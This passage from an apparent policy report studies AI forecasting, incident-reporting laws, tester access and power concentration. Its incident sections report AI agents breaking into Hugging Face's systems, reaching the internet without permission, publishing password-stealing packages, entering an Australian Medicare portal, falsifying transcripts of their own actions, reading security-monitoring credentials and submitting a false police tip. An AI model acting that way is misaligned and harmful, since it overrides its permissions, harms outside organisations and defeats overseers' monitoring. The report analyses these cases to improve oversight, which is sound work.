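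Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, makes the broader accusation that AGI is the subject of "deep hype". Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but deep hype lasts because it promises a transformation of civilisation that is too far off to check now. Uncertainty about the technology leaves room for grand stories, which attract venture capital, and the money makes the stories look credible. Meanwhile, regulation comes to seem obsolete, and private companies come to seem the natural stewards of the future.

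This describes some executives' speeches better than it describes METR's measurements or the dated predictions in *AI 2027*, which people can check and have checked. The paper is a theoretical reading of public statements and does not measure how much those statements affected investment. The AI Futures Project also asks for a pause in frontier development and then an international agreement, which would restrict AI companies, though investors can still believe the predicted date and ignore that request.

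### Forecasts as an argument for racing

A forecast that powerful AI is imminent could bring about the race that the forecasters fear. A government that expects powerful AI in 20 years has time to negotiate, but one that expects it in two may decide that talks would take too long, that a rival will not wait, and that it should relax safeguards and spend whatever it takes to finish first.

*Situational Awareness* argued along these lines for an American crash programme. Lifland and colleagues start from a similar date but reach the opposite conclusion. They say that companies are not on track to align a superhuman researcher and that China could probably steal the training recipe, so hurrying would gain the United States little. Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, a story in which a race between the United States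 and China makes matters worse. It is not known whether reading it made him more or less inclined to race.

Readers may take a short timeline as a reason for racing or for restraint, depending on what they already believe about rivals and the dangers of AI. A forecaster can influence their conclusion by explaining what would happen to the winner of a race, but officials may read only the predicted date.

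A finding about one company could provoke its rivals more than a general trend would. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) told OpenAI and Google that a competitor had roughly doubled its pace, and the game-theory models give conflicting results on whether such news makes rivals more reckless. The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

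The redactions suggest that this kind of monitoring can produce information useful to competitors, and that a careful evaluator can avoid publishing it. But outsiders then have to trust METR's judgement on a number that forecasters now rely on heavily. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

### Independent measurements as advertising

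A high place on METR's chart can help sell a model, as other test scores do. *How to game the METR plot* argues that developers can easily inflate the measurement, even by accident, because the task topics are public. A company that trains on similar problems would raise its model's measured time horizon without improving the model much in general.

Companies have manipulated other rankings. According to Sarma and colleagues, Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 Maverick for conversational style and submitted it to a public leaderboard, but released a substantially different version.

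Monitoring a company's research can produce even better publicity. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) in effect presented METR's warning as "Anthropic is developing its AI twice as fast as a year ago", which an investor could read as good news. Newsroom America mentions that Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public in a very successful offering. This doesn't show that the company used the report to attract buyers.

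METR can reduce the advertising value of its estimates by publishing wide error ranges and reporting failures on open-ended tasks as prominently as successes. It also publishes every estimate it considers sound for a public model, so a company cannot suppress an unflattering one. These practices protect people who read the reports more than those who see only the chart.

### From Epoch to Mechanize

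In April 2025 three former Epoch researchers founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work and sells training tasks to AI developers. One of them was Tamay Besiroglu, who had spoken for Epoch in the FrontierMath dispute. To people who had supported Epoch because they wanted slower or safer AI, this looked like talent moving directly from Epoch to work that opposed their goals.

The skills overlap closely. Forecasters study which abilities models still lack, and the automatically scored tests that evaluators build can double as training tasks.

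How much harm followed depends on what the founders would have done otherwise. They could have joined an AI company directly, and other businesses already sold training tasks. But their time at Epoch may have given them a reputation and contacts that helped them raise money. The charge would be considerably stronger with evidence that developers chose Mechanize's tasks over competitors' because of methods its founders had worked out at Epoch.

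People also move from AI companies to forecasting. Kokotajlo left OpenAI, where he could say little in public about the future of AI, and set up a group to discuss it publicly. A forecasting organisation can ask new staff about their plans, but it cannot stop them from changing their minds. Several people at Epoch had also never thought of their work as an attempt to slow AI down.

### The cost of a missed date

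Forecasters usually give probabilities, but headline writers usually reduce them to a single year, which readers treat as a firm prediction. When that year passes uneventfully, officials who took the warning seriously look foolish. They then pay less attention to the next warning, even though it may be right.

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts in response to new evidence, but someone who saw only the headlines might conclude that it was guessing. In a January 2026 post, summarised in Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*, the group corrected press reports about its changing dates and explained that it had never been confident of 2027. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November the group was pointing to 2027 again,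 but for a more demanding milestone.

If AI does not surpass top experts before 2028, critics would say that forecasters had raised a false alarm, even if their probability had been exactly right. If the chance that AI does so is between 35 and 65 percent, there is also a 35 to 65 percent chance that it will not.

Grading old predictions in public and showing how a forecast works both help. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that nobody knew what time horizon would correspond to automated coding, or whether any finite one would. They switched to a method based on how much faster AI makes programmers. It assumes that the extra speed doubles at regular intervals, so programmers who now work 1.5 times as fast would later work two, three and then five times as fast. This method can go wrong if programmers misjudge the gain. In a 2025 trial by METR,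 experienced developers believed that AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower.

### What outsiders gain

Supporters of publication reply to most of these stories that AI companies already know how fast they are moving. Anthropic would learn little about itself from a published chart, but legislators, journalists and safety researchers can learn a great deal from one, and they can't act on a warning unless someone publishes it.

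Mowshowitz casts some doubt on this too, asking why anyone needed "three people from METR" to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their pace. If the information was already public, the report could not speed up rivals much or warn anyone new. Yet forecasters who follow the companies for a living changed their forecasts by a year or more after an independent group confirmed the claim. They evidently trust company statements less because the companies are self-interested, and independent measurement removes some of that distrust. Rivals may be just as skeptical of the statements, in which case they learn something from the report as well.

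AI may soon make ordinary forecasts easy to get. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found AI agents statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its benchmark. An investor or a general could then ask a model for a forecast in private. Measurements from inside AI companies would still be scarce, because an agent cannot infer them from public data.

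There is still little evidence that governments act on any of this. Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, and IFP used Epoch's data when it assessed the employees' letter on pacing AI. These cases show that forecasts reach people with influence, but not that they improve decisions. Showing that would require an example of an agency that changed a budget or deadline because of a published figure it could not have got from the companies.

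Sarma and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on triggers for reviewing a policy, such as AI completing software projects that last several weeks without help, or automating more than half of AI research. Triggers don't require anyone to accept a forecast date, so they limit the damage when such a date is missed. Mowshowitz similarly says that a plan should not assume there is time beyond 2027, but should still work if nothing dramatic happens that year.

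Someone has to be able to tell when a trigger has been reached. In March 2026, METR (2026) acknowledged that none of its tasks would take a person more than 30 hours, so it could not have detected a model that could do several weeks of work. Only the AI companies can see what share of their research AI automates. METR's stay at Anthropic is the closest thing to a measurement of that share, and Anthropic decided which evidence the public could read.

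## Incident reporting and transparency laws

Incident-reporting laws limit a company's control over what outsiders learn about its failures. In July 2025, China and the European Union were the only jurisdictions with such rules for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed their own laws, and the accidents of 2026 show how much these rules would require companies to report.

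### From an accident to a lesson

A reporting system has six steps and can fail at any of them.

1. Detection. Someone at the company has to notice the event. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes how an OpenAI team saw AI agents using a software tool as an improvised message board, and reaching the internet without permission, about two months before the July break-in. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the message board, but the staff on call let the test continue.
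2. Qualification. Someone has to decide whether the event meets the legal definition. In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and keys. OpenAI did not report this to European regulators.
3. The deadline. The clock usually starts when the company discovers the event, so a company that notices three months late can still report on time.
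4. The recipient. The report has to reach someone who can act on it. Neither the European rules nor the two state laws require a company to tell the organisation its model broke into, though privacy laws sometimes do.
5. Analysis. The receiving agency needs enough facts to work out the cause, and staff who can understand them. California asks for little more than a date, a "short and plain" description and the reason the event qualifies.
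6. The return of lessons. Other developers need to hear about a weakness while they can still fix it. California's agency can pass a report to other officials but not to other AI companies.

### Three sets of rules

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets deadlines for these reports and lists what they should contain. The American rules in the table come from California's *SB 53* (2025) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

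| | EU AI Act and code | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Access to or theft of model weights that leads to death or injury; loss of control that does so; harm from a "catastrophic risk"; a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases such a risk | The same four categories |
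| Deadline | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Follow-up | Code: every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolution | Optional | Optional |
| Confidentiality | Officials must protect what they receive but may share it with foreign regulators | Exempt from public-records requests; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Exempt from public-records requests; anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |
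| Maximum penalty | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Both states define a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A model could therefore escape from its developer and break into another company without causing a reportable incident, if the harm stayed below those thresholds.

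The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents the 72-hour reporting deadline as an improvement on California's 15 days. The deadline is shorter, but it applies to the same rare events. A more useful difference is that New York's deadline runs from when a company knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened, so the company can't delay reporting by waiting for certainty.

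The penalties differ far more. A company with a worldwide turnover of $10 billion could face a European fine of up to $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum of $1 million. California and New York both require every frontier developer to report, but they fine only those with annual revenue above $500 million. For the smallest company that California can fine, the maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York had originally set its maximum fines at $10 million and $30 million. New York also delayed enforcement until January 2027, so the law did not bind anyone during the accidents of 2026.

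### Did the law compel OpenAI to report?

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, according to Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, and also informed the European AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that this apparent success for the EU's rules was partly luck, because the law's requirements are unclear at several points.

Lawmakers wrote the Act's definition of a serious incident for finished AI systems and did not adapt it when they added rules for the underlying models. Of the four kinds of harm it lists, only "serious harm to property" plausibly fits the break-in. Lawyers seem to understand property here as physical objects, in which case OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in.

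The European Commission reads the definition more broadly. Its guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, such as a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment. On this reading, the model can be the attacker as well as the target. The code, which OpenAI signed, says much the same. Neither document binds a court, but LawAI finds the reading persuasive because the duty is meant to keep regulators informed about dangerous models. The attack involved about 700 agents, which also suggests that the breach was serious.

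Another difficulty is that the Act mainly covers models on the EU market. The main attacker was an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI had released it on July 9, before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. LawAI argues that Sol's role brought the incident under the Act, and that a report then had to cover the internal model too. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much better argument for not reporting the incident.

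So the law probably required a report if courts follow the Commission, but probably did not if they read the definition literally. The threat of a fine can't have been a strong motive in July, because the Commission's enforcement powers began only on August 2 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). OpenAI also had other reasons to be open, since Hugging Face already knew about the attack. OpenAI told the AI Office nothing about the RubyGems case, and LawAI suspects the unclear definition is part of the reason.

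### Who heard, and when

Hugging Face discovered the July attack on its own. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation as saying that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it. In August, OpenAI published a detailed technical report that covered the warnings it had missed.

Other victims waited much longer to be notified. On June 18 an OpenAI research model entered a restricted portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible, on September 10, 84 days later. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. About two weeks later, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech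 at the United Nations and complained to Sam Altman about the delay, according to Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*. Three other government systems may have been affected. Emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that the Australian government caused some of the later delay.

In the police case, a badly designed task led Claude Haiku 4.5 to submit a false tip to a Philadelphia police website for unsolved murders on July 18. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages (Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)). Anthropic notified the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police objected to the delay, which they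 described as two months, though it was 81 days.

None of the rules in the table would clearly have shortened either wait. Nobody died or was injured, so neither state's law applied. The Medicare breach might count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the European code, but that code gives a company five days to report from when it learns its model was involved. If OpenAI had learned of it on September 6, a report on September 10 would have been on time. The report would also have gone to Brussels, whereas Albanese complained that Australia had not been told. A duty to notify the affected organisation would be simple to add and hard to object to, since the victim usually needs to know first.

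### What other industries have measured

Services Australia, a public agency with a legal duty to report data breaches, has often reported them late. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of 165 breaches that the agency reported to Australia's privacy regulator between the 2018–19 and 2024–25 financial years. The agency reported 117 of them, or 71 percent, at least 50 days after becoming aware of them. A deadline that nobody enforces is therefore unlikely to produce prompt reports from AI companies, which have investors to worry about and more to lose by reporting.

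In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospitals' incident reporting systems had captured only about 14 percent of the events in which Medicare patients were harmed. In most of the missed cases, staff had not thought of the event as something to report. AI companies should be able to do better because they can keep a record of nearly everything their models do, though the records help only if a company decides to search them. Anthropic was able to search its old test runs for break-ins, whereas a hospital can't review past operations in the same way.

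Aviation has the most admired incident reporting system. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have sent confidential reports of errors and near misses to NASA, which removes identifying details and has no power to punish anyone. The aviation regulator waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes. NASA has received about two million reports, which is good evidence that people trust the system but weaker evidence that it made flying safer, since aircraft and training also improved over those decades.

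Part of this design transfers poorly to AI. There are hundreds of thousands of American pilots but only about five frontier AI companies in the West, so even a report without names would often reveal the company. Pilots also report their own mistakes and receive protection themselves, whereas the engineer who saw a failure at an AI company is usually not the one who would pay the fine. The closest equivalent is a reporting channel that protects employees, with separate terms for the company.

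### Companies that prefer not to look

Reporting laws could backfire if they give companies a reason not to look for problems. A company has to report what it discovers, so it can avoid reports by investigating less.

Suppose a search of old records costs $1 million in staff time and would reveal five incidents, each of which would cost $3 million in legal fees and lost business once reported. Searching would cost the company $16 million in total, while not searching would cost nothing unless somebody else found out. California's fine for failing to report doesn't change this, because it applies only to incidents the company has discovered. Even if the law also required a search, and regulators had a 10 percent chance of catching a company that skipped it, the fine would have to be $160 million to make searching worthwhile. The maximum European fine reaches that level for companies with a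 turnover above about $5.3 billion. This calculation leaves out the benefit of fixing the weakness before it causes something worse, which may be why Anthropic searched its records without a legal order.

California requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use, by default every three months. LawAI finds a similar incentive here, since a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing those risks less thoroughly. LawAI proposes requiring developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. That would help, provided someone checks the procedures. For example, an auditor could stage harmless break-ins and count how many the company notices.

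### Candour and liability

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which covers a parallel duty for high-risk AI systems, gives reporting two purposes, early warning and accountability. These purposes conflict when a company expects its report to be used against it. For example, the code asks for a root cause analysis, in which a conscientious engineer would write down what colleagues overlooked.

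OpenAI admitted in its technical report that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena earlier that week and that other states had asked the company to preserve documents. The subpoena came before the report, so the admission did not cause it. But a cautious lawyer would probably have deleted the admission, and the next company may follow such advice.

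The Commission has tried to reassure companies by making clear in its reporting template that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes. LawAI suggests going further with a safe harbour, as in aviation, which would protect companies from sanctions over incidents they report. In a milder version, the AI Office would treat companies as acting in good faith if they report everything, and would focus on monitoring them.

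A reckless company could use a safe harbour to escape punishment by confessing, so the safe harbour should exclude deliberate violations and late reports. It also protects a company only from the authority that grants it, so an EU safe harbour would not bind Alabama or stop the victims of an attack from suing. California does better at keeping reports confidential than at separating incident reporting from enforcement. Its attorney general can handle incident reports and is also the only person who can sue for the fines.

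### Silence or a flood

DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism that many terms in the EU's definition are undefined or vague. When a reporting duty is vague, companies may report nothing, as OpenAI did over RubyGems, or report everything to protect themselves.

The number of reports would vary widely depending on which incidents companies must report. In 100,000 test runs, a duty to report every unsanctioned action would produce more than 8,000 reports at the rate AISI found in its July tests, while a duty to report only break-ins would produce about four at Anthropic's rate. An agency with a small staff could investigate four incidents properly, but if it received 8,000 reports, it could only count them. The European code reduces the problem a little by letting a company combine similar incidents in one report.

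LawAI wants California to base incident reporting on observable events instead of judgements about risk. A company would have to report any theft of unreleased weights, any autonomous cyberattack by a model and any case in which a model gets around its developer's controls, whether or not harm follows. The state could add categories by regulation as models change. The governor has already ordered officials to recommend a new definition that covers events like the Hugging Face break-in.

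This is much clearer than asking whether a model "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", but getting around controls is a broad category. A model that uses a blocked website to finish a harmless task has arguably done so, and Anthropic's internal reviews suggest that such cases are common. The definition would need a minimum level of seriousness, which brings back some of the judgement that LawAI wants to remove.

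### Details that help attackers

A useful incident report explains how an attack worked, but that explanation can also help other attackers. OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a tool that many companies use to store software. Publishing such a flaw before other users can fix it would leave them all open to attack.

The state laws prevent this by keeping reports out of public view and letting companies redact the documents they publish. As a result, developers learn little from each other's incidents, since an anonymised annual summary comes far too late for a developer who runs the same vulnerable tool. LawAI proposes letting California send confidential alerts to developers who share a weakness and publish anonymised findings promptly in urgent cases. Confidential alerts answer the objection about attackers better than general secrecy does, because they reach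 the people who can fix the problem. They could still reveal something to rivals about an unreleased model's abilities, so an alert should describe the weakness and leave out the model's performance.

### The burden on smaller companies

The worry that compliance costs entrench the largest companies is weak for incident reports alone. California's form has four items, and the California and New York laws apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, which is very expensive. New York also makes large developers pay for its new office.

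Monitoring every run and investigating every alarm costs more, and a company under all three regimes has to meet three sets of deadlines and fill out three sets of forms. Both states would let a company comply by meeting an equally strict federal standard, if their agencies designate one. LawAI has proposed that some AI rules take effect only once AI can do the compliance work cheaply, for example for no more than $10,000 per model evaluated. This would protect small companies, but it would work poorly for incident reporting, because the most informative accidents may happen while monitoring is still expensive.

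### Reassuring numbers

An official count of incidents can mislead readers about which company is safer. Suppose one company has 20 incidents a year and notices 80 percent of them, while another has 60 and notices 10 percent. The first would file 16 reports and the second only six. A customer or legislator who compared the totals would favour the less safe company, and might push the more careful one to look less hard for incidents.

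The contents of incident reports can also be misleading. LawAI observes that regulated companies commonly submit inaccurate or outdated data and that agencies often lack the resources to hold them to account. Officials should therefore publish evidence about incident detection alongside any incident count, and question any sudden fall in reports.

### Near misses, insiders and investigators

OpenAI's warnings in May and June are the best argument for reporting near misses, which the European code defines as situations where a serious incident could have happened but did not. The code calls for information about near misses only as part of a report on a serious incident, so the warnings would have reached regulators after the break-in they might have helped to prevent. LawAI would have California require reports of near misses that the developer itself considers important to public safety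 or national security. A company could abuse that discretion, but it would be awkward to explain later why it had judged an event unimportant after its staff had discussed it for weeks.

Whistleblower protection helps employees report an event even if their company decides it does not qualify as a reportable incident. Under SB 53, a large developer must run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the same punishment without the disclosure.

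The protection covers only employees whose job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. The July break-in probably fell outside California's definition, so keeping quiet about it would not in itself have broken the reporting rule. An employee who went to the attorney general would have had to argue that the company was a catastrophic danger or had violated another part of the law, such as the duty to follow its own safety framework. Broader state law still protects other employees who report violations. The European code merely lists a lack of retaliation as one sign of a healthy company.

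A technical investigation is most useful when a company's own report is incomplete, but SB 53 does not let the emergency office that receives the reports order one, or even require a second report. LawAI wants the office to be able to compel records and testimony, have outside experts examine the systems, and publish the findings. Under its proposal, companies would also have to preserve evidence for five years, as signatories of the European code already promise to do with their incident records.

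Preserving a company's records may not be enough. In the Hugging Face case, some agents falsified the transcripts of their own actions, and others read stored credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring. An investigator who arrived weeks later would need logs that the models could not have altered. Companies have to set up such logs before an incident, and none of the three sets of rules specifically requires them.

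## How the interventions help or hinder one another

Most of the six candidates depend on one another. Incident reporting, for example, relies partly on good security because investigators need tamper-proof logs. Any estimate of what one candidate achieves requires assumptions about the others.

Suppose tests catch 70 percent of dangerous models, and a company that gets a bad result withholds the model 30 percent of the time by choice or 90 percent of the time if the law requires it. Testing without the law leads companies to withhold 21 percent of dangerous models (0.7 × 0.3). The law without tests leads them to withhold none, because nobody knows which models it applies to. With both, they withhold 63 percent. Tests that catch 90 percent would add 6 percentage points without the law but 18 with it, so if a law were coming, a funder who judged better tests by today's conditions would undervalue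 them threefold. These gains also depend on security. If thieves take a third of the withheld models, the share that stays withheld falls from 63 percent to 42 percent.

### Security against outside scrutiny

Some interventions hinder one another. Outside testers learn more when they have deeper access to a model, but a spy could also exploit each extra kind of access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out three levels of access.

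| Level | What testers can do | What they can find | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Question the model, including versions without safety training, and read its reasoning | Obvious dangers | Use of a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Also retrain the model on their own data and see the probability of each word it produces | Hidden skills; more reliable scores from fewer runs | The model's size and design; ways around its safeguards |
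| AL3 (white-box) | Also read and change the model's internal states and inspect its safety filters directly | Behaviour that questioning misses, such as backdoors | In the worst case, the weights |

Testers also need documents and time. The European code of practice treats 20 working days as adequate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues point out that extra documents are of little use to testers who have no time to read them. A company in a hurry can partly make up for short testing time by giving deeper access, since testers who see the model's probabilities need fewer runs. Documents cannot replace white-box access when testers search for backdoors, which are very hard to find by questioning a model, even with its full training data. A company that worries about sabotage therefore has a security reason to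 give testers white-box access.

An AI company also has reasons to deny access to outside testers. Testers who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another, and a dishonest tester could use a model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack.

Access to a restricted AI model can spread quickly. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few members of a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group guessed the model's location from earlier leaked information about the company's habits. Anthropic had given access to about 40 companies, where thousands of people could probably use the model. David Lindner, a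 security executive, said a leak "was bound to happen" and became more likely with each addition to the group with authorized access.

This case shows the risk of wide access more than the risk of using testers. If each person with access has a one in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of a leak is 95 percent with 3,000 people and 1 percent with ten testers. The forum members also gained only the use of the model, which is a smaller loss than theft of its weights. But testers with white-box access could leak much more than an ordinary user, and ten testers might be a large share of the people with access to a secret internal model.

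### Letting testers in without letting the model out

Much of the solution is ordinary practice in other industries. Testers can work through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Their accounts can expire automatically, logs can record what they do, and contracts can forbid them to share what they learn. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of an audit team read especially sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise material that no outsider may see. The board, and sometimes a regulator, would get the full report, and the public would get a redacted one.

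Ideally, testing would be double-blind. The testers could not copy the model, and the developer could not see the tests, so it could not train the model to pass them. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a way to do this with a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read.

1. The sealed hardware proves that it is genuine and is running the agreed software.
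2. The developer sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted tests.
3. The hardware decrypts both, runs the tests and records a digital fingerprint of the model.
4. Customers can later use the fingerprint to check that they are getting the model the auditor tested.

Companies already sell part of this. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in sealed hardware and lets anyone verify which versions of the model and its instructions Microsoft has approved. Anthropic has published a similar design.

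These systems suit a fixed set of tests better than open-ended research. A tester studying a model's internal states has to see some of them to decide what to try next, and anything the tester sees has left the sealed area. Charnock and colleagues add that the tools still need to become more efficient for large computations, and that secure enclaves require all parties to be online at once.

By mid-2026 researchers broadly agreed that secure arrangements for deep access were possible, but companies had adopted few of them. In January, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model, and of no company that had allowed evaluators more than 20 working days. They thought AL2 was clearly feasible for companies, because existing contracts and interfaces could handle most of its risks. So AL2 depends mainly on whether companies are willing to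 provide it, while AL3 still requires engineering work.

### Fewer developers or more

Better engineering helps less with the question of how many people should be able to build powerful AI. In a November 2025 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology explained why many people in AI safety prefer a small number. Two leading developers can agree on precautions more easily than ten can, and a regulator can watch them more closely. But even if keeping the number small prevents a disaster, it leaves a few people in charge of an extremely powerful technology, and Toner sees little in history to suggest that this would go well for everyone else.

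Spreading the technology widely makes domination harder but gives more developers the chance to make a catastrophic mistake. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that efforts against a takeover by AI and efforts against a takeover by the wrong humans "tend to offset each other". Export controls are one example. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed both Karnofsky and Toner, suggested that other countries would be vulnerable to exploitation if nearly all advanced chips were in the United States. Toner thought this was probably right.

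A break-even calculation like the one for government capacity shows what is at stake. Suppose a measure restricts advanced AI to a few closely supervised developers. It cuts the chance of losing control, *p*, by a tenth, and adds two percentage points to the chance of lasting power concentration. If the two outcomes are equally bad and the risks simply add up, total risk changes by

0.02 − 0.1*p*.

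This is zero when *p* is 20 percent. Below that, the measure does harm.

| Estimated chance of losing control | Risk removed (points) | Risk added (points) | Change in total risk (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 2 | +1.99 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 2 | +1.5 |
| 20% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 50% | 5 | 2 | −3 |

The measure's net effect therefore changes sign well inside Wiblin's range of 0.1 to 50 percent. Averaging the two extremes doesn't settle the question, because the ordinary average is about 25 percent, which favours the measure, while the geometric mean, which gives equal weight to equal ratios, is about 2 percent, which counts against it. The break-even point also depends on values. It falls to 10 percent for someone who thinks power concentration is half as bad as losing control, and rises to 40 percent for someone who thinks it is twice as bad.

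The opposite measure would spread AI more widely, cutting the risk of power concentration by a tenth and adding two percentage points to the risk of losing control. It lowers the combined risk only if the risk of power concentration is above 20 percent. Someone who puts both risks at 10 percent should reject both measures. For someone who puts both at 30 percent, either measure would lower the combined risk by one point, but they can hardly restrict AI and spread it at the same time. Toner considers the view that both dangers are serious the one people have thought about least.

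Safeguards can make a restrictive measure acceptable to more people. If they cut its side effect from two points to 0.2, the measure breaks even for someone whose estimate is 2 percent. For someone whose estimate is 0.1 percent, the side effect would have to be below 0.01 points. A measure that noticeably concentrates power is therefore unlikely to be robustly positive across the whole range of estimates, however well it works against loss of control.

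This is why Toner and Wiblin look for measures that reduce one risk without raising the other. Toner's list includes more disclosure by companies, technical capacity in government, defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, and basic research into how AI systems work. Government capacity is the doubtful item, since a later government could misuse it. Wiblin gives a better example, a tool that finds hidden goals in a model. It would catch both a goal that arose by accident in training and a secret loyalty that someone had planted. Protection against sabotage helps with both risks for the same reason. Karnofsky notes that it could stop an AI system that does a company's research from planting its own loyalties in later models.

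### Combinations that repair a weakness

A duty to disclose what models can do removes much of the secrecy that strong security creates, provided officials can protect what they receive. Evaluations and security can also support each other. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes policies in which a company says in advance which dangerous abilities would oblige it to tighten security, and promises to halt development if its security isn't ready. This makes expensive security closer to a low-regret action. People who think the dangerous abilities are decades away have little to object to, because if they are right, the company never has to pay for the extra security. Painter, METR's policy director, has also seen such policies lead companies to hire more security staff, since managers realise that weak security could delay their next model.

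But the pairing can backfire if the company runs the tests. A developer with fewer than 30 employees told Painter that meeting the higher security requirements might take the whole team off its research. Like a duty to report incidents, this gives the company a reason not to look thoroughly for problems. Outside testers reduce that incentive, and cheaper security tools would too.

Early versions of these policies also had an escape clause that let a company carry on if it believed rivals had already made the world dangerous, provided it told the authorities and called for government action. Painter thought it quite likely that developers would feel pressure to break their own limits because others had. A legal duty would remove this option for every company in one country, but not for competitors abroad.

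Defensive work also depends on other interventions. Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when people learn that a dangerous ability will become widely available and when it does. Forecasts and evaluations show when the buffer begins, security can lengthen it, and governments can use it to prepare, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Without the warning, preparation may start too late. Wiblin cautions that defences against new pandemics might be too hard to build in time, which would leave keeping the ability from spreading as the only option. The buffer also does little to protect against a misaligned model.

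The riskiest combination is probably extreme security with a single developer and no outside oversight. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how a US government project to build human-level AI could be made safer, without endorsing such a project. Its proposals include rapid reporting of dangerous abilities, rules for pausing, internal auditors and a board of technical experts with binding authority. Some of these would work alone, but others need to be introduced together. For example, a US system for urgent intelligence, begun in 1959, cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour, but a similar system for AI would achieve little if nobody who received the warnings could stop the project.

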